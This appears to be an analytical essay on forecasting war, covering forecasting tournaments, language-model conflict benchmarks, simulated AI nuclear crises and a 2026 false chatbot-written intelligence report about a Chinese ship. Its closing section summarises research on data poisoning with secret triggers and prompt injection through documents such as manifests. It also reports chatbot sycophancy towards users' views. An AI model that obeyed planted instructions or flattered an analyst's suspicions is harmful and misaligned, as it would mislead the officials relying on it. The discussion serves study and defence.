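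The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Tetlock, won the tournament. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) covers 743 of its volunteer forecasters, who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events in two years. They were more intelligent and knew more about politics than the general population, and those who forecast well in one period tended to keep doing so.

Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues reported in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that the project's best method beat the simple average of untrained volunteers working alone by 60% and the other teams by 40%. They had randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions, so they could estimate where some of the gains came from.

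| Source of the gain | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Recruiting and keeping better forecasters | 10% of the lead over other teams |
| Training in avoiding common biases | 10% better than no training |
| Working in teams or prediction markets | 10% better than working alone |
| Weighting and adjusting the combined forecast | a further 35% better than a plain average |

The largest gain came from how the forecasts were combined after people had made them. The method gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined forecast away from 50%. Suppose ten people each learn a different fact that points towards a coup, and each says 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew all ten facts would be much more confident. Squaring the odds, the same kind of correction that Mandel and Barnes used, moves 70% to about 84%. This works only if people know different things. If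 all ten read the same newspaper story, the adjustment makes the group overconfident, much as counting one press report several times would have misled Moscow.

Each year the project put the top 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, in teams of twelve. They kept their lead over the average forecaster, although some psychologists had expected them to lose it because a few people in any large group will have been lucky. In the second year, their averaged forecasts beat the accuracy target IARPA had set for the fourth year.

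These results come from the winning team, but IARPA set the questions and the scoring rule, so they are much better evidence than a vendor's claim. They are less informative about warning. The best method was on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of its daily forecasts, but that count includes the last days of each question, when the answer may have been nearly obvious. Tetlock and colleagues also described the volunteers as hardly overconfident, comparable to weather forecasters, but Friedman notes that events the volunteers gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time.

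### Volunteers against analysts with secret information

The most famous claim about the project is that its forecasters did about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read secret intercepts. It first appeared in a November 2013 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, who attributed it to a participant in the project.

The published comparison is between the Good Judgment Project's volunteer forecasters and the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which opened on the US government's classified network in 2010. The market's users traded contracts that paid out if an event happened, so a price of 60 points out of 100 meant a 60% chance. According to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the classified market on 139 questions in 2013–14. The volunteers included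 both ordinary forecasters and superforecasters, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler acknowledge that nobody tested superforecasters directly against analysts.

technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, raised a more serious objection. The researchers had tried many ways of combining the volunteers' forecasts and compared the best one, chosen afterwards, with the market. (The researchers answered that several other methods were within 2% of it.) The project's own prediction market did about as well as the classified one, and the plain average of its volunteers did notably worse.

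So most of the 34.7% probably came from better arithmetic, and there is little support here for the claim that amateurs forecast better than analysts. But the two markets tied even though only one group of traders had access to secrets, so the secrets seem to have added little on these questions. They might add more on a question about a planned attack, which one intercepted order can settle. The analysts also weren't necessarily forecasting in their own fields, since the market let a specialist on the Horn of Africa bet on the rouble.

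Researchers also disagree about whether the classified market forecast more accurately than ordinary intelligence reports. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) had readers turn the wording of 99 forecasts in US reports into probabilities. The market's probabilities were closer to the truth by 0.114 on average. Mandel replied in *Too soon to tell* that the evidence did not settle the question. One problem is that the readers' average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, although they were all interpreting the same reports. The reports also scored better when the readers were better forecasters themselves, so the test partly measured the readers' own forecasting skill.

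The market had little effect on the reports that policymakers read. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts on it, but finished intelligence reports cited it only about twice a year. IARPA, whose job was to develop new methods, could find no other office willing to take the market over, and funding ran out in 2020.

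Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 officials who knew about the market or ACE and asked how such projects could outlast the research stage. Sixty per cent mentioned bureaucratic politics, such as analysts having no professional reason to use the forecasts, and 56% mentioned officials' lack of interest in probabilities. Only 8% said the methods were hard to understand. These interviewees knew the tools better than most officials would, but their answers suggest that a more accurate machine would not automatically get more attention.

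### People helped by machines

IARPA next ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which tested whether people and machines together could forecast better than people alone. One entrant, SAGE, showed volunteers forecasts from statistical models, which they could use as a starting point for their own. It then combined human and machine forecasts, giving more weight to recent forecasts and skilled forecasters and correcting for overconfidence.

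Benjamin and colleagues (2023) report in *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* that 1,085 people used SAGE, a hybrid forecasting system, to forecast 398 questions over eight months. The system was more accurate than a baseline of people who had no machine forecasts. The developers evaluated their own system, but the questions were about real events that had not yet happened, and other systems faced the same questions.

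USC Viterbi's *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (2020) reports that one of the questions was how much oil Venezuela would produce in October 2019. A statistical model can help with that because oil output has a long monthly record. There is no such record for predicting whether a president will order an invasion, so success averaged over all 398 questions may not carry over to forecasts of war.

### How a language model can already know the answer

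Language models can attempt both kinds of question because they can process news as well as numbers, but they are harder to test than SAGE's models. A language model learns from text published up to a certain date, its training cutoff. If a model trained on text from 2024 were asked whether Russia will invade Ukraine during 2022, it would very probably answer yes, because its training text covers the invasion. Because of this problem, which researchers call leakage, its Brier score on that question would be close to zero but would not show whether it could have given a warning in 2021.

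Asking only about events after the training cutoff removes the most obvious form of leakage, but others remain if the model can search for news. An article dated before the event may have been updated since, and a search engine may rank an obscure old report highly because later events made it important. The choice of questions can also leak information. Someone writing questions in 2026 about the autumn of 2023 is much more likely to ask about an attack on Israel than someone writing them in the summer of 2023 would have been.

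Live tests, such as IARPA's tests of human forecasters in ACE, avoid these problems because nobody knows the answers yet. ForecastBench, a public benchmark, and Metaculus's AI tournaments work this way. In late 2025, superforecasters still led the best language models on ForecastBench, though the gap had been shrinking, and models have improved a great deal since. The benchmark's overall score combines questions about armed conflict with questions about share prices, the weather and economic statistics, so a model could match the superforecasters overall and still be worse at forecasting wars.

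A test of one-year forecasts takes a year, and by then developers have usually replaced the model. Most of the detailed tests of language models on armed conflict are therefore backtests, run on models that are already old.

### Language models and armed conflict

*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 could predict if conflict in a country would escalate, ease, continue unchanged or be absent in a given month. The model made predictions first from its training alone, and then with evidence retrieved for it.

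| Country | Correct, own knowledge | Correct, with retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sudan | 75% | 73% |
| Iran | 47% | 34% |
| Israel | 41% | 38% |
| Ethiopia | 27% | 27% |
| Somalia | 17% | 14% |

The evidence did not raise accuracy in any of the five countries. GPT-4's 75% accuracy for Sudan is weak evidence of skill, because its other scores there match exactly those of a model that gave the same label every month and was right whenever that label applied.

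Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, ran a larger test with two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3. The task was to predict whether deaths over 30 days would exceed 130% of their recent level in one of 22 countries. The 660 test cases included 132 escalations. Nemkova scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × escalations caught / (alarms raised + actual escalations)

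A perfect score is 1. Always predicting escalation catches all 132 escalations with 660 alarms and scores 264/792, or 0.33, so any useful method has to beat that. The simplest methods compared were a rule that predicted escalation whenever deaths had risen sharply in the past fortnight, and a logistic regression that used eleven measures of recent violence but not the country they came from. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall that Nemkova reports.

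| Method | Escalations caught (of 132) | False alarms (of 528 other cases) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict escalation | 132 | 528 | 0.33 |
| Recent rise continues | 43 | 106 | 0.31 |
| Logistic regression | 78 | 178 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 | 110 | 346 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 68 | 205 | 0.33 |

The logistic regression did best, although about 70% of its alarms were false. The language models' predictions depended mostly on the country, not the month. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries that get little English-language news coverage relative to the violence they suffer, such as Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o never predicted escalation in Israel, Iran, Poland or Belarus, so it missed the escalation in Israel in October 2023.

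Nemkova concludes that language models categorise conflicts instead of forecasting them, but the study's design made that result likely. The regression received recent death counts, while the language models received only the country's name and the dates. Nobody could tell a quiet month in Somalia from a dangerous one with only that information.

A second version of the test gave the language models the number of violent events in each of the previous three months, and most of their scores fell. Llama's overall score dropped to 0.25 and GPT-4o's to 0.17, well below the score for always predicting escalation. These results are harder to excuse, but the regression still had better information, because it used data on deaths as well as events and the task was to predict deaths. Nemkova acknowledges this, and that the test did not cover newer models or those that reason at length before answering.

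Leakage is unlikely to explain the language models' poor results. Nemkova did not separate events before the models' training cutoffs from those after, but a model that had seen the outcomes in training should have done better.

*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection* (Nemkova and Indukuri, August 2026) tested Llama 3.3 on 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine between late 2023 and early 2026. Escalations made up 21% of the cases. For each case, the model received 60 days of conflict statistics, economic indicators and news topics, along with the forecasts of two conventional machine-learning models. It had to predict whether deaths in the next two weeks would exceed 130% of their recent level.

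The researchers tested whether a language model forecasts better if it reviews its own answer. In the full system, Llama made a forecast and then chose the main reason for doubt from a list that included conflicting sources and outdated evidence. A fixed rule then determined its next step. If the sources conflicted, for example, it had to compare them one by one. Other versions left out parts of this procedure.

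| Version | Escalations caught (of 65) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single forecast, no review | 25 | 0.28 |
| General review | 33 | 0.30 |
| Review with a randomly chosen kind of doubt | 38 | 0.34 |
| Full system | 44 | 0.38 |

The full system caught 19 more escalations than a single forecast did. But always predicting escalation would have scored 0.35 on these cases, better than every version except the full one. Even the full system may not be better than this baseline, since its margin of error is 0.32 to 0.44. With GPT-4o in place of Llama, a randomly chosen kind of doubt did slightly better than one the model had diagnosed (0.345 against 0.328). In a test on twelve other countries, the full system scored 0.28 and the general review 0.29.

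Nemkova and Indukuri do not report how the two conventional models would have scored on their own, so it is unclear whether Llama improved the forecasts it was given or made them worse. There is some reason to suspect it made them worse, since a simple regression beat Llama on a similar task in Nemkova's other study.

The system's probabilities carried almost no information. After statistical recalibration, every version had a Brier score of about 0.166, the same as a forecaster would get by ignoring the evidence and giving every case a 21% chance (0.21 × 0.79).

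## Language models predicting an opponent in simulated crises

In Nemkova's tests, language models predicted whether deaths would rise, not what a government would decide. Predictions of decisions are harder to test because real decisions are rare, but in a simulated crisis both sides make one every turn. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crisis games and predict each other's moves.

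### How the games worked

Each game put two models in charge of rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army. Every turn, each model chose one of 30 options without seeing the other's choice. The model that chose the more aggressive option gained territory, and a lead of 5 points won the game outright.

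Payne gave each option a value, hidden from the models, based on the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder". Complete surrender was worth −95, all-out conventional war 100, a nuclear strike on a military target 450, a threat to destroy cities 850, and all-out nuclear war 1,000.

Before choosing an action, each model wrote an assessment of the crisis, named the option it expected the opponent to pick, and rated its confidence as high, medium or low. It then announced an intention but did not have to follow it. The opponent saw that announcement only after the turn, and could review announcements and actions from the last five turns.

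Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once. Over 329 turns they made about 650 forecasts.

| Model | Forecasts | Average error (points) | Average lean | Within 50 points | Too low by 200 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 190 | 85 | 6 too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | about 280 | 97 | 43 too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 180 | 149 | 55 too high | 51% | 8% |

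GPT-5.2 tended to expect more restraint from its opponents than they showed, and Gemini expected more aggression. Payne calls the models generally accurate predictors, but this is hard to judge because he does not report how well a forecast of "same as last turn" would have done. That kind of forecast beat most of the models entered in an earlier VIEWS competition.

The ladder's uneven spacing also makes some prediction errors look small. Its lower steps are 10 points apart and its upper steps 50 to 150, so a model that predicted a border probe (50) but faced all-out conventional war (100) was off by only 50 points. The average error looks larger when compared with the average action, which scored between 78 and 200 points depending on the model and the type of game.

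GPT-5.2's error of 97 is probably too low as well. About 80 of its 280 forecasts came from one quiet game, a 40-turn match against itself in which neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons (125). If its error in that game averaged 30 points, its error in the other games would be about 124, which is closer to Gemini's than to Claude's.

### A danger named and then discounted

In one 12-turn standoff, Claude led GPT-5.2 by 3.98 points at turn 11. Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had hinted at nuclear action before without following through. It wrote that this suggested "internal constraints", but that "desperation may override those constraints". Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, meaning a test explosion (250), but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities (850) and won the game.

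Claude lost the game because its prediction was 600 points too low, but that miss adds only three points to its average error over about 190 forecasts.

Claude wrongly gave more weight to GPT-5.2's earlier behaviour than to its situation. GPT-5.2 was losing and had almost no time left to recover. In games without a deadline, it lost all four of its matches against other models and rarely used nuclear weapons. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in all eight and won six. Israeli analysts made a similar mistake in 1973, when they expected another Egyptian exercise after years of them.

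In a game whose scenario included a warning of an imminent first strike, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might hide the move to a real strategic attack, but then predicted only a nuclear threat (350). GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning (950), so this prediction was also 600 points too low.

The format may make these failures look worse than they were. Each model had to name one option, so it could not report that a demonstration was likely but that there was a one in four chance of something far worse. If that was Claude's estimate, a demonstration was the right single answer. Researchers would need a model's probability for each option to tell whether it underweighted the danger it described.

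### Nobody has checked the confidence ratings

Payne recorded a confidence rating with every forecast but does not compare the ratings with the forecasts' accuracy. He set out to test whether the models' views of their own abilities matched their performance, but his evidence is mostly quotations. For example, GPT-5.2 wrote that it could "calibrate uncertainty" but had not used this to make better predictions. In a plain-language summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne writes that shortly before a nuclear attack, Gemini "confidently predicted" that GPT-5.2 would be passive, but he gives no rating for that forecast.

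Payne put the code and full results online, so anyone could sort the 650 forecasts by rating and count how often each group was right. Nobody seems to have published such a count. It would show whether forecasts rated "high" came true more often than those rated "low", but not whether the ratings were calibrated, because "high" might mean 60% or 95%.

### Accidents that looked like intentions

Whenever a model chose an option at the nuclear level (125 or above), the program could randomly replace it with one that was one to three steps higher. The chance of this was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on whether the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high in its forecast. A high rating therefore apparently made accidental escalation three times as likely as a low one.

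Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games, and only the model that had the accident was told it was accidental. The prompts suggested telling the other side, but no model did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After one accident by Claude, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had "a consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character rather than their circumstances.

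An opponent had some reason to assume intent, because Claude often deliberately went further than it had announced. But based on Payne's percentages, actions exceeded announcements by 50 points or more about 105 times across all the games. There were 46 accidents, so as many as four in ten of those cases could have been accidental. A good forecaster would have treated an accident as a serious possibility each time.

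The accident rule also produced two of the tournament's three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 chose 950 in one game and 725 in the other, and the program raised both to 1,000. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 is also described as having "chosen" it in some of the paper's footnotes, but according to the main text it did not.

Accidents probably inflate the forecasting errors too, because Payne's tables seem to use the final action instead of the one the model chose. If each accident added 150 points, the 46 accidents would account for about 10 points of the average error. They could matter more for the roughly 57 predictions that were at least 200 points too low, because an accident of two or three steps often adds that much. Accidents don't explain the two failures under deadlines, since both predictions were 600 points below the action GPT-5.2 had chosen.

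### Predicting a model and predicting a person

The opponent in every game was another language model, so the results provide little evidence of how well a model would predict a human leader. Another model might be easier to predict than a person because it was trained on similar text, or harder because its behaviour can change sharply with its instructions.

The models also had help in describing their opponents. GPT-5.2 judged that its opponent's leader was prone to "dramatic gestures" and had "dangerously high" risk tolerance. Both phrases were in the intelligence briefing given to every model playing that side. Payne presents the models' assessments, including this one, as perceptive and says that they emerged "organically", but repeating a briefing is much easier than inferring intent from behaviour.

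GPT-5.2 went beyond the briefing when it tried to explain why Claude kept doing more than it had announced. It concluded that Claude had "poor self-calibration". Payne thinks that Claude did this deliberately and that GPT-5.2, which usually kept its word, was projecting its own habits onto an opponent. Grabo would have called this projection mirror-imaging.

Payne had no human players for comparison. The closest study that did is *Human vs. Machine* (2024), in which Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a scenario of a crisis between the United States and China to language models and 214 national security experts. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario altered the models' choices. According to Payne, the models also failed to capture meaningful variation in opponents' characteristics. That would be a serious flaw in a chatbot meant to imitate a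 particular president, but the study only compared the choices of models and experts and did not test how well either predicted an opponent.

Benchmarks of foreign-policy choices have the same limit. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, tested several models on 400 scenarios. Its *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* reports that all of them were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States, Britain and France than when advising Russia or China. An analyst who used such a model to stand in for Moscow might therefore see Russia as more restrained than it is. But the benchmark has no correct answers, so it cannot show which recommendations resemble what governments would do.

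*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a later study from CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on 151 scenarios and asked every question five times. On questions about nuclear escalation, the answers were unstable, and all five agreed only 43% of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use most often when advising North Korea.

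This instability is a problem for Payne's results because he ran only about three games per scenario. A second run might have changed who won and which model looked like the best forecaster. Skyresearch's critical blog post *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?* estimates that the whole tournament cost $26 to $29, so cost does not seem to have prevented more games. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that newer models might behave differently. Newer models have since replaced all three he tested, and no published study seems to have repeated his forecasting test with them.

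### How much the rules decided

The rules of Payne's games rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory option gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two choices was larger. Players could only lose ground by choosing one of the eight options for making concessions, and no model used any of them in 21 games. Some prompts also encouraged escalation. In the first-strike scenario, both players were told that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate".

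Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently under the same rules and prompts, so the rules alone cannot explain the results. This is a good answer to the charge that the prompts dictated every move, but it doesn't show that a model that predicts well in this game would predict well elsewhere, because part of the skill is working out what the rules reward.

Other games suggest that a model's behavior in one crisis game is a poor guide to its behavior in another. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision on the last turn of a game, as adviser to a nuclear-armed country facing an opponent without nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2, which had been restrained in Payne's games without a deadline, launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of the test.

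The language of the prompt also mattered. When the model's side was already winning easily, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in French, while Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of runs in English and 100% in French. Someone simulating a French president would have to choose which language the model works in, and that choice could determine the prediction.

*Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player strategy game with newer models such as GPT-5.5, shows more directly that the rules have a large effect on how models win. In the first 18 matches, every win was nuclear. After several rule changes, including halving the strength of each side's base so that a conventional attack could succeed, the nuclear share fell to 28 of 36 matches (78%).

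Leo Keay argues in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the British defence think tank RUSI, that abstract games like Payne's offer limited insight into real escalation. Keay gave a language model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, and had it work through a war over Taiwan in 2030 hundreds of times. Nuclear use was usually limited, and it tended to come when a side was losing the regional war, not when its survival was at stake. Keay found the same pattern in exercises with human players, which lends the result some support. But the model's material included lessons from such exercises, so the agreement partly reflects what the model was given.

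Keay also thinks that prediction is the wrong benchmark for these systems, and that their value lies in laying out the ways a crisis could go. That is a reasonable use for planners looking for weak points in a strategy. But a list of possible paths does not help an analyst judge whether a particular government is about to attack unless someone can say how likely each path is.

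## The false report about a Chinese ship in 2026, and trust in machine assessments

In the spring of 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that was wrong about the ship's cargo. An analyst had written the report with a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing anonymous sources.

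### From a cargo list to aircraft in the air

The ship was in the Middle East, and the United States was at war with Iran. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026) gives a detailed summary of CNN's account, in which the mistake travelled like this:

1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
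2. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess that intelligence.
3. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo.
4. The analyst used AI a second time to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report.
5. The report circulated in the military with the claim that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
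6. US forces prepared to intercept the ship.
7. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely and discovered both the chatbot and the error.

Some parts of the story have more support than others. The counts below come from Israel National News and the passages of CNN's story that Slashdot reprinted in *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

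| Claim | CNN's sources |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | Two |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |
| Similar AI errors had happened elsewhere in US intelligence | One |

The outline of the story is fairly well supported for an anonymous account, but the claim that the report almost started a war is one person's guess about how China would have reacted. An older case suggests that war was not the most likely result. In July 1993 the US government accused the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed the ship for weeks until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port. The inspectors found no such chemicals. The affair caused lasting anger in China but no fighting.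 But an armed boarding in the middle of a war, without China's consent, would have been more dangerous than the 1993 inspection.

The *Yinhe* also shows that intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without a chatbot.

CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff", so the difference may not matter much. The accounts also do not identify the ship, its owner, or the weapons programme the parts were supposedly for. It is not clear whether the chatbot expressed any doubt, or whether the analyst compared its answer with the manifest.

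The most useful missing detail is why officials looked at the report again. It would show whether a routine check caught the mistake, meaning the safeguards worked, though very late, or whether the military was lucky that one officer happened to be curious.

Some details changed as other outlets repeated the story. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with discovering that AI had generated the report, but in CNN's version, officials discovered this.

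The chatbot's known error was about what the ship was carrying, and none of the accounts describes it assessing what China wanted. People decided that the cargo was dangerous enough to justify stopping the ship by force, and they would have had some reason to if the chatbot had been right about the cargo.

### Reactions in Washington and Beijing

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. Within days, three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. They also asked whether there had been other serious, undisclosed failures. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released did not independently establish the reported failures.

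The senators blamed a policy of adopting AI quickly. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced a strategy to give the department's three million staff leading AI models at every classification level. Officials told CNN that parts of the government were using different tools under different safety standards, according to The Jerusalem Post.

Two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, raised the episode again in a letter to President Trump in late October. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that they asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November. Their letter also cited reports that in December 2025 Trump had spent hours talking to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and had asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of President Maduro. If those reports are right,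 Trump got a forecast of a foreign population's behaviour directly from a chatbot, at a meeting with Musk, without needing an analyst.

*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, quotes analysts but no officials. Shen Yi of Fudan University thought the Chinese and US governments could agree on ways to stop technical failures from turning into crises without sharing their algorithms or military data. Tian Feng, formerly of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommended the old practice of checking information against several sources.

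### Jervis on misperception

Jervis set out his theory in a 1968 article, *Hypotheses on Misperception*, and in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. He mainly argued that people fit new information to what they already believe. He thought this was sometimes reasonable, because most evidence about foreign governments is ambiguous, and an analyst who abandoned a well-supported view at every odd report would be wrong more often. Scientists also keep a good theory when one experimental result conflicts with it.

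People go wrong when they do this too much without noticing. They treat evidence that fits their belief as proof of it, although it may fit other explanations equally well. Jervis also argued that people are less likely to change their minds when contradictory information arrives bit by bit, because they can explain away each piece separately.

People interpret new information in light of what they are already thinking about. An officer who has spent the day on Iran's nuclear programme will read an unclear description of machine parts differently than a customs inspector would. The readers of the report about the Chinese ship were fighting a war with Iran, so they presumably found it easy to believe that the ship's cargo was nuclear.

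Jervis thought that leaders tend to see other states as more hostile, centralised and coordinated than they are, and to overestimate how far other states' actions are aimed at them. Accidents, private business and quarrels between ministries then look like parts of one plan. An analyst may learn little about the Chinese government from a cargo on a Chinese ship, since shippers and shipowners have purposes of their own.

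Suspicion is sometimes right despite these tendencies. The French and German intelligence services underestimated Russia's intentions in 2022, and Israel underestimated Hamas in 2023. Jervis argued that threatening a frightened state can start a spiral of hostility, while conciliating an aggressive one can invite an attack. A machine that only made its users less suspicious would therefore not be enough.

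### Machines that people believed and machines they ignored

Three older cases show how much depends on whether people accept a machine's output.

| Case | What the machine reported | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet satellite warning, September 1983 | Five American missiles in flight (false) | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm |
| USS *Vincennes*, July 1988 | An Iranian airliner climbing (true) | The crew believed it was a fighter diving to attack and shot it down, killing 290 people |
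| US Patriot missile battery, March 2003 | A British jet was an incoming missile (false) | The crew fired, killing both airmen |

Jervis's theory fits the *Vincennes* best. The ship had been fighting Iranian gunboats that morning, and a US Navy investigation concluded that crew members had unconsciously distorted the data to match the attack they expected. That expectation did not affect the ship's computer, which recorded the plane's altitude correctly.

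Petrov also fitted the evidence to what he already believed, and he was right. He did not expect a real first strike to consist of only five missiles, and ground radar detected no missiles. His case is a reason to design systems that their users can overrule. The Patriot crew had about as little time as Petrov but accepted the computer's classification.

These cases are famous because of how they ended, so they cannot show how often people are right to overrule a machine.

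### How machines could reduce misperception

A machine can give the same piece of evidence the same weight on a calm day and during a fight. There is good evidence from other fields that this consistency helps. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) compared experts' judgements with statistical rules in 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, and the experts were clearly better in at most 16%.

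Those studies covered common events, such as patients relapsing, so researchers could learn the right weights from many past cases. There are far fewer past wars and secret weapons shipments to learn from. Consistency is less valuable when the weights are guesses, as they seem to have been in the KGB's computer model.

A machine can also be required to attach a probability to every claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program reads 100,000 cargo lists, one of which includes nuclear parts. It catches that one, but mistakes ordinary cargo for nuclear parts once in every 1,000 lists. It will raise about 100 false alarms along with the true one, so a flagged ship has about a 1% chance of carrying nuclear parts. An officer who sees that figure is more likely to ask for another check before sending a boarding party than one who reads only that the ship is carrying nuclear parts.

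The calculation depends on knowing how often the program makes mistakes, and few users know that for a chatbot. The probabilities from Nemkova and Indukuri's language model were almost uninformative, even after recalibration.

Jervis recommended that governments assign devil's advocates to argue against the prevailing view. A junior analyst who does this every week may damage their career, but a program can do it every time without that risk. An office could require a chatbot to give the strongest innocent explanation for any suspicious cargo before a report goes out.

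AI can sometimes change people's minds. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans talk to a version of GPT-4 that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. The participants' confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

But the researchers had instructed that model to disagree. Without such instructions, chatbots often lean towards what the user seems to think. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, found this tendency in five leading AI assistants in 2023. An analyst who asks whether a cargo could be part of a weapons programme may therefore get a more alarming answer than one who asks what the cargo is.

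### How machines could amplify it

The second use of AI in the ship episode may have done as much harm as the first. A reader can tell when an analyst's note is hesitant, but a standard intelligence report looks the same whether the analyst spent a week on it or a minute, and a language model writes fluently even when it is wrong. The polished format probably removed signs that would have made a reader suspicious.

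Shared errors are harder to notice. Analysts gain confidence when two independent sources agree, but two offices that ask copies of the same model the same question have only one source. Different models may not be independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

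A false report can also later seem to confirm itself, as happened in the KGB's project. If an agency stores an AI-written report in the database that its chatbots search, the next analyst who asks about the ship may receive the first analyst's mistake as evidence.

Speed makes each of these problems worse. When an analyst takes three days to produce a report, colleagues have three days to ask about it. A chatbot can produce one within minutes, but checking a cargo with a port or a shipping agent takes as long as before. Supporters of fast adoption reply that an adversary with AI will not wait. That is a serious argument during a battle, but in this case somebody could presumably have checked the manifest while others watched the ship.

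Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The Decoder quoted him in *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an article about a strike on a school. He also said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades, which suggests that the people who should do the checking may be missing.

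### Planted data

An adversary could try to trick a chatbot that reads large amounts of text by publishing material written to mislead it, though nobody has suggested that this happened in the ship episode. Egypt's announcement in 1973 that it was releasing reservists was aimed at human analysts. A modern government could publish hundreds of articles about such a release, in many languages, mainly for machines to find.

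One method is to plant text where developers collect training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues showed that 250 planted documents were enough to make a model respond to a secret trigger phrase with gibberish. The number was about the same for small models and for models trained on more than 20 times as much text. Gibberish is easy to spot, so the experiment doesn't show that so few documents could make a model misjudge one country's intentions.

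Another method is to manipulate a model through the documents it reads while it is working. Kai Greshake and colleagues showed in their 2023 paper *Not What You've Signed Up For* that instructions hidden in a web page could take over a chatbot that read the page. People outside the government also write ships' manifests, so a smuggler could in principle word one so that a model classifies the cargo as harmless, and a hostile state could provoke a false alarm in the same way.

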